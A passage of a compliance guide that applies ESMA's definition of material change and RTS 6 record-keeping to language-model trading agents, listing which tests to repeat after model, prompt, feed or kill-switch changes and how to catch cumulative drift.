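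ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision logic, new markets, a different data feed, changes to the kill switch and retraining a machine-learning model. A firm can apply the same definition to a language-model agent and, after each material change, repeat the tests it could affect.

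| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Replays, source check, trading without real orders and a small live deployment |
| New prompt | Replays, source check and trading without real orders |
| New news feed | Source check, with reports from that feed |
| New price feed | Checks of single rules, and drills with stale and missing prices |
| New limit or kill-switch code | Checks of single rules and all drills |
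| New broker or exchange connection | Conformance tests, all drills and a small live deployment |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the rest of the software stays the same. Four of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena inspected now include settings for much newer models than the papers used. TradingAgents uses GPT-6 Sol by default, so someone who installs it today gets a different agent from the one in the paper. An AI company may also update a model without changing its name, so a firm should record the exact version and, where possible, prevent automatic updates. If it can't prevent them, it can show the agent the same 100 market situations every day and look for changes in its answers.

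Prompt changes need the same discipline as software changes. A small edit, such as telling the agent to "protect capital", might make it sell sooner in a falling market. RTS 6 requires firms to record what each material software change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. Firms can keep the same records for prompt changes.

ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm repeats its tests only when an edit changes the share of situations in which the agent sells by more than five percentage points. If the share starts at 10% and five edits each add three points, it reaches 25% without any new tests. The firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last fully tested version instead of the previous one. The second edit would then bring the difference to six points and trigger new tests.
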